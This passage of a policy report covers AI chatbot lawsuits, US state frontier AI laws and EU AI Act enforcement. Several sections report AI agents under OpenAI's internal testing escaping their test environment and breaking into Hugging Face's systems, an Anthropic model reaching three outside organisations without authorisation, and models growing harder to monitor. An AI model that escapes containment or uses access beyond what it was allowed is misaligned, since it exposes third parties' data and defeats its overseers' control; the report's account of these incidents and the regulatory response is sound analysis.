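Garcia's complaint made a lot of information public before any regulator did. It quoted her son's conversations at length and described Google's refusal to release LaMDA and the concerns of Google's researchers about how people would respond to such a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened its inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, eleven months after she sued. That month, Garcia (2025) testified to a Senate committee and attached papers from her case as exhibits.

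The families had most of this evidence before discovery because they had their children's phones, and chat logs record what a chatbot wrote and when. Few victims of a drug or a boiler explosion had such detailed evidence. Courts can also order a company to produce another person's logs. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She alleges that OpenAI already knew he was dangerous.

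The settlement in *Garcia* ended the case before a trial could make more of Google's internal documents public.

Character.AI announced new safety features the day Garcia sued, according to Cheddar. In November 2025, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. The timing suggests the lawsuits had some effect, though they were not the only pressure on the companies. The FTC had begun its inquiry before Character.AI restricted teenagers, and in October 2025 California's governor signed a law requiring chatbot operators to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content (Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

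### The social media cases

Lawyers developed many of these arguments in lawsuits against social media companies, which also described addictive features as design defects. A federal judge in California let some of those claims proceed in 2023, but the first California jury trial was not due to start until 27 January 2026. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before then, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants, according to the Associated Press's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). Stan puts the resulting verdicts against social media companies at $375 million by June.

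Several states brought a separate case against Meta, and an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, was due to hear it in August (Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). Meta settled with state attorneys general that month. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI, whose alleged methods of keeping users engaged resemble Meta's.

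If the chatbot cases take as long as the lawsuits against social media companies, the first verdicts will concern models that OpenAI has already replaced. But the chatbot plaintiffs have some advantages over the social media plaintiffs. They have a record of each conversation, and the defendant's own product generated the replies.

### Should juries decide?

In *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against leaving AI to the courts. It objects that lawsuits are slow and costly and that companies learn little from them. By its figures, lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on tort claims, an even larger share than Polinsky and Shavell estimated for product liability. When one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, a court may need years to decide who was at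 fault. Meanwhile, developers cannot tell what counts as responsible practice, and small ones cannot afford to find out. R Street would rely on disclosure, industry-written standards, supervised trials of new products and cheaper ways to settle disputes. It would keep courts for serious misconduct and for enforcing those standards.

*Garcia* supports some of this criticism. After fifteen months of litigation, other developers knew that a judge would let a jury consider certain design features, but not which features were defective or what they should have done instead. They couldn't learn this from the settlement either, because it was secret.

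R Street's alternative depends on customers knowing enough to avoid careless companies. Garcia's complaint alleges that she and her husband did not know what the app was like, that its rating presented it as suitable for a twelve-year-old, and that even her son's therapist looked elsewhere for the cause. Disclosure rules might have helped, but none existed, and one parent could sue without waiting for a legislature. R Street accepts that companies should sometimes pay when a defective system causes a tangible injury, so it mainly objects to broader and vaguer claims.

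Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, argued in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the decision to let her case proceed sent companies a clear signal. A verdict would send a much clearer one. In *Raine*, both sides rely on the same chat history, and jurors can read all of it, including the referrals to crisis help and whatever came between them. They don't need to understand how a language model works to decide whether ChatGPT's responses to a suicidal 16-year-old were acceptable. The residents on Cambridge's review board handled a harder technical question. But the Supreme Court worried in *Riegel* that a jury sees only the injured person, and that concern applies here too, since hundreds of millions of other people use ChatGPT.

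### Suing before a catastrophe

After executives at leading AI companies said their technology could threaten humanity, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether anyone can sue to prevent the harm. The first obstacle in federal court is standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), plaintiffs must show that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury of their own, that it results from the defendant's conduct, and that a court order could remedy it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it has accepted a "substantial risk" in some cases.

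Under a related rule, ripeness, a court will not decide a dispute that depends on events that may never happen. State courts have their own versions of these rules, some of them looser, but a negligence claim for damages still requires an injury.

These rules can exclude a risk that is very large in total. Suppose a model carried a 0.1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that would kill 10 million of the 330 million people in the United States. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, but each person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 33,000, and nobody could say that their injury was impending.

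The neighbours in *Duke Power* had standing to challenge the liability cap before any nuclear accident because the plants would heat two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal operation. Someone who fears a pathogen designed with a model's help has no such everyday injury. The woman who feared her former boyfriend was able to get an order in advance because she could name the user, the threat and the likely victim. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the judge only had to keep it blocked.

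A suit after a cyber or biological catastrophe would face different problems. The evidence that makes the chatbot cases strong would probably be missing, because the attacker would hold the conversation logs and might have used a copied model that sent no records to the developer. The developer would argue that the attacker's crime, not its model, caused the harm. The ordinary test for a design defect, which is whether the product worked as its user expected, also fits badly. A criminal who asks for a computer worm and receives one has a product that works as expected. Plaintiffs would have to argue that the model's dangers outweighed its benefits, which would mean weighing all its other uses.

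Chatbot injuries also happen one at a time, so a company can learn from the first lawsuit and protect later users, as Character.AI did within about two years of Sewell Setzer's death. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, a developer has no such opportunity, and the punitive damages Weil proposes also fail.

The state suits are the most relevant to frontier risk. Several complaints accuse OpenAI of releasing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that might commit computer crimes or deceive their users. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested its agents. An attorney general can bring such a claim without waiting for a death. But the states rely mostly on laws against deceiving consumers, so their case is strongest where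 OpenAI broke a promise about safety. A developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue, unless another law required it to disclose its risks.

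## State frontier AI laws in California and New York

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own plan. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Legislators in both states first passed stricter bills, but both governors insisted on milder versions.

### SB 1047 and the veto

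State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers).

Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. Before training a model, they would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation hurt someone or threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.

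The bill also proposed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for industry, open-source developers and experts in safety and weapons. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold each year, subject to the board's approval. This arrangement was close to the division of work Scherer recommended.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After Wiener amended it, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

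Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied the same strict standards to large models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose an alternative. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers choose their own safety practices but must disclose evidence that the government can check. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, that January. He rewrote it in July around the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29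 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights
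- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses

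All frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the same office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

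Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's threshold for large developers. But the law leaves existing rights to sue in place, so a victim could still bring a negligence claim and point to any promise the developer broke.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition may therefore not cover a computer worm that a model writes for a criminal who then releases it himself, however much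 damage the worm does.

The law sets no safety standard of its own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, argues that the state should collect evidence first, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed. Both arguments are reasonable for a technology this new, but a developer that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it.

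### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it also required developers to adopt safety protocols before release, review them annually and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

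Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale back New York's RAISE Act after technology companies lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). In a memorandum quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The state senate approved the amendments by 58 votes to one, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

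The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the new penalties and notes that private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

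| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10^26 operations and $100 million | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations and $100 million | same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | reasonable care to prevent critical harm | publish a framework and follow it | no release if the risk is unreasonable | publish a framework and follow it |
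| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | attorney general and emergency services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

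The largest remaining difference is the regulator. New York is creating a frontier AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can make rules as well as receive reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it shares enforcement with the attorney general. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly collects and reviews reports. If New York's office hires people who understand frontier models, it could ask developers for evidence that neither law requires.

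### Models below the threshold

Both laws use computing power as a stand-in for danger. This is useful because a developer can estimate computing power before training begins. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later adjustments to the model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The statute does not mention the computing power that another model used to produce the training data.

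A model trained with less computing power than SB 53's threshold is not a frontier model under the law, however capable it is. A developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to its frontier models. The state could not penalise it for releasing a model below the threshold without a transparency report, and the law only encourages it to report that model's accidents. A company whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under the law, even if one of them was the most capable in the world. Outsiders may also struggle to tell which models are covered, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used.

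The whistleblower protection is broader. It covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, so a safety employee could still warn the attorney general about a model below the size threshold.

As algorithms improve, equally capable models can fall below a fixed computing threshold. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model took 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 2025, an equally capable one would take 9 × 10^25 in 2026, and the law would no longer cover it even though it was no safer. Congress made a similar mistake in 1852, when it wrote the 110-pound pressure standard for steamboat boilers into the statute.

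An earlier version of SB 53 avoided this problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, reports that the attorney general would have had the power to change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy the bill's opponents. California's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. New York's regulator can write rules, but a rule ordinarily cannot override a definition in the statute.

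California passed its first frontier AI law quickly, enacting SB 53 less than nine months after it was introduced and less than two years after SB 1047 was introduced. Updating the law may be harder than passing it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, also applies to SB 53, which he signed with the same compute threshold.

### The first serious incident

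In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho describes.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which generally means dozens of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and involves a materially increased risk of catastrophe. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five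 customer datasets, a near miss of the kind the law mostly does not cover.

Legislators had narrowed the definition deliberately. According to the committee's analysis, limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" was one of the changes made for the bill's opponents. SB 1047 would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, so it would have been much more likely to apply to the break-in. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. The steamboat law of 1852 was better designed in this respect because it made engineers report near misses.

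California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more by investigating. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face incident.

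Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports Bonta's claim that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable". The penalties may be small. The unfair competition penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, so 80 violations would cost $400,000 if a court counted each incident once. But Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order it to change how it works, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties.

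The public will learn little from the reports that developers file under SB 53. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. The first official summary, not due until 2027, will go to the governor and legislature, and it will combine the incidents and omit the companies' names. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit. But, as with the FDA's hidden reports on medical devices, confidentiality may keep injured people from discovering that they have a claim.

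Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with an executive order in September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent private bodies to verify developers' safety claims, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The resulting recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further than SB 1047. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing both during training and before release, and broaden incident reporting. It could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

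Most of these proposals would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue them.

### Who shaped the laws

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Labour unions, civil society groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. OpenAI also lobbied against it.

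The critics won other concessions besides the changes to incidents and definitions. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes. A researcher outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a suspected violation of the law but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law.

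Many of these changes came in amendments dated 5 September 2025, six days before a committee hearing. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Although the process was formally open, it favoured organisations that already had lobbyists in Sacramento.

Whether this amounts to capture depends on the amendment. A higher revenue threshold spares smaller companies some paperwork, and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. The narrower definition of an incident is harder to defend. SB 53 was meant to gather evidence about risks, but this change kept evidence from the state and mainly benefited the companies that held it.

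Companies sometimes lobby for stricter rules too. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a concern that smaller competitors could struggle to afford these safeguards. The proposal may still be good, since it would address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

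Both sides have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A legislator considering a bill like Bores's would notice these sums, even though they are not lobbying expenses.

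Early research suggests that industry also influences policy in subtler ways. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The interviews cannot show how much industry influence changed any particular law.

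The small number of experts makes independence difficult even without lobbying. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group and contributed to *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the same guide, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that California can recruit some of these people too. A state that wants independent advice on frontier AI competes for staff with the companies it regulates, though these moves are not evidence that anyone's advice was biased.

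### The federal order against state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul approved the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure rules.

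An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The argument about forced disclosure may be stronger, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A safety report on whether a model can help build weapons is more factual, but a developer could still object to having to explain its opinions about uncertain risks.

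The order has not stopped the states so far. New York completed its amendments three months later, and Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law. In November 2026, California was still carrying out SB 53 and planning to extend it.

Congress could displace the state laws much more effectively than the president can, and some 2026 federal bills contain preemption clauses. California and New York have prepared for the milder possibility that federal rules will exist alongside their own. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to the state's, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a similar provision in the RAISE Act. A developer could then satisfy several governments with one report, but California might not receive a copy, because SB 53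 does not require that federal reports be shared with the state.

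## The European Union: a dedicated regulator and new product liability rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has had a regulator that can demand documents from frontier developers, test their models and order a dangerous model off the European market. This regulator, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A separate law makes it easier for people to sue over harm from software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

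### Models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and regulates general-purpose models separately. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

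The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its test results and number of users. As algorithms improve, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the national governments object. California's legislators kept this power for themselves.

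The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it
- protect it, and the computers that hold it, from theft and attack
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"

The Act counts an incident as serious only if it involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Like California's SB 53, it therefore leaves out many near misses.

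*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Office can use in sequence. It can first demand documents, including technical records and information about training data. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

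The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. A developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement

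The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its draft classified AI systems by use, which suited software that screens job applicants but not a model with thousands of uses. National governments and the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Those rules nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed letting the developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Negotiators kept the binding duties in the December deal but left much of the detail to a code of practice.

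The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office spent that year receiving information from developers and discussing compliance with them. Models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

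Enforcement therefore began more than five years after the proposal. California's SB 53 passed much faster, but gave no official the power to test a model or take it off the market.

### Writing the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office organised the drafting, led by thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part from September 2024, including developers, academics, authors' groups and campaigners. They commented on three drafts before the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

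The Code requires developers to assess four risks in every model with systemic risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must send the Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also have independent experts evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, although the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include them. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify that decision to the Office.

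The main developers also had their own workshops with the experts who wrote the Code. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that everyone else had much less access. In the large online meetings, other participants could do little more than submit written questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

The Office had a practical reason to hold separate workshops for the developers, who knew which tests were feasible and would have to carry them out. But if a developer said in these workshops that a rule was unworkable, no independent engineer or campaigner was present to disagree.

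The drafts offer some evidence of what this access achieved. An early draft required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third made this optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Discrimination is not among the four risks that developers must always assess under the final Code, though they are to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other dangers. Because the developers' workshops were closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' arguments caused the change.

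The process favoured the companies, but they did not get everything they wanted, and the result falls well short of regulatory capture. The Code kept outside evaluation, which technology trade groups had criticised, whereas California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Authors and publishers complained that the copyright chapter did too little to protect their work.

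A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. According to Christoph, the Commission says it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

### The AI Office's staff

The EU AI Office took about two years to reach the size that the Commission had announced for its opening. In May 2024, the Commission said the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later counted just over 125. In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Parliament that the number had passed 140. Just over 40 of these staff worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European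 Commission’s AI Office*.

Forty specialists could read a handful of developers' safety reports but would struggle to repeat many of the tests. Christoph cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

In June 2026, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a systemic risk. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

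It has also opened ways for outsiders to raise problems before anyone is injured. Anyone can file a complaint (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Employees can report violations confidentially, and companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. A separate Advisory Forum has two elected chairs, one from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

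The Office also has to promote AI. The European Commission says it encourages innovation as well as enforcing the rules, and one of its units works on "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Office's conflict is probably milder, since the most advanced models are mostly American and nobody has accused it of hiding a test result. But it answers to commissioners who also want Europe's AI companies to catch up, and they might find it harder to restrict a model from Mistral than one from OpenAI.

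### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some leading developers how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of models after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.

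By then, the Office had two serious incidents to examine: OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the Act. But according to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

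In September, a Commission spokesman warned that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel contributed questions. The Office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk adds that the Office wanted information about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The power to ask is valuable because neither California's definition of an incident nor the EU's would by itself have required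 a company to report all of this.

The Office may not be able to punish what it finds. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore think the incidents fall outside the Act. The opposing argument is that the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks arising from "development". People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither reading is obviously wrong. A broad exemption would leave the Office unable to act at the stage when an untested model is most likely to surprise its developer.

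In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

A fine could take much longer. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023, and fined the company two years later. Under draft rules, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

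Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged European leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. They also noted that the strictest duties still depended on what developers reported about themselves, and asked for enough capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Office has shown that it can question developers well, but it has not yet shown that it can detect false information in their replies.

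### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. Under the resulting law, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The law did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models.

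The Commission mainly argued that companies could not sensibly comply until European standards bodies had written the technical standards, which were late. National governments were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of the single contact point for their supervisors, which was due the previous August, according to 高. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models, saying that unclear and overlapping rules put Europe at a disadvantage.

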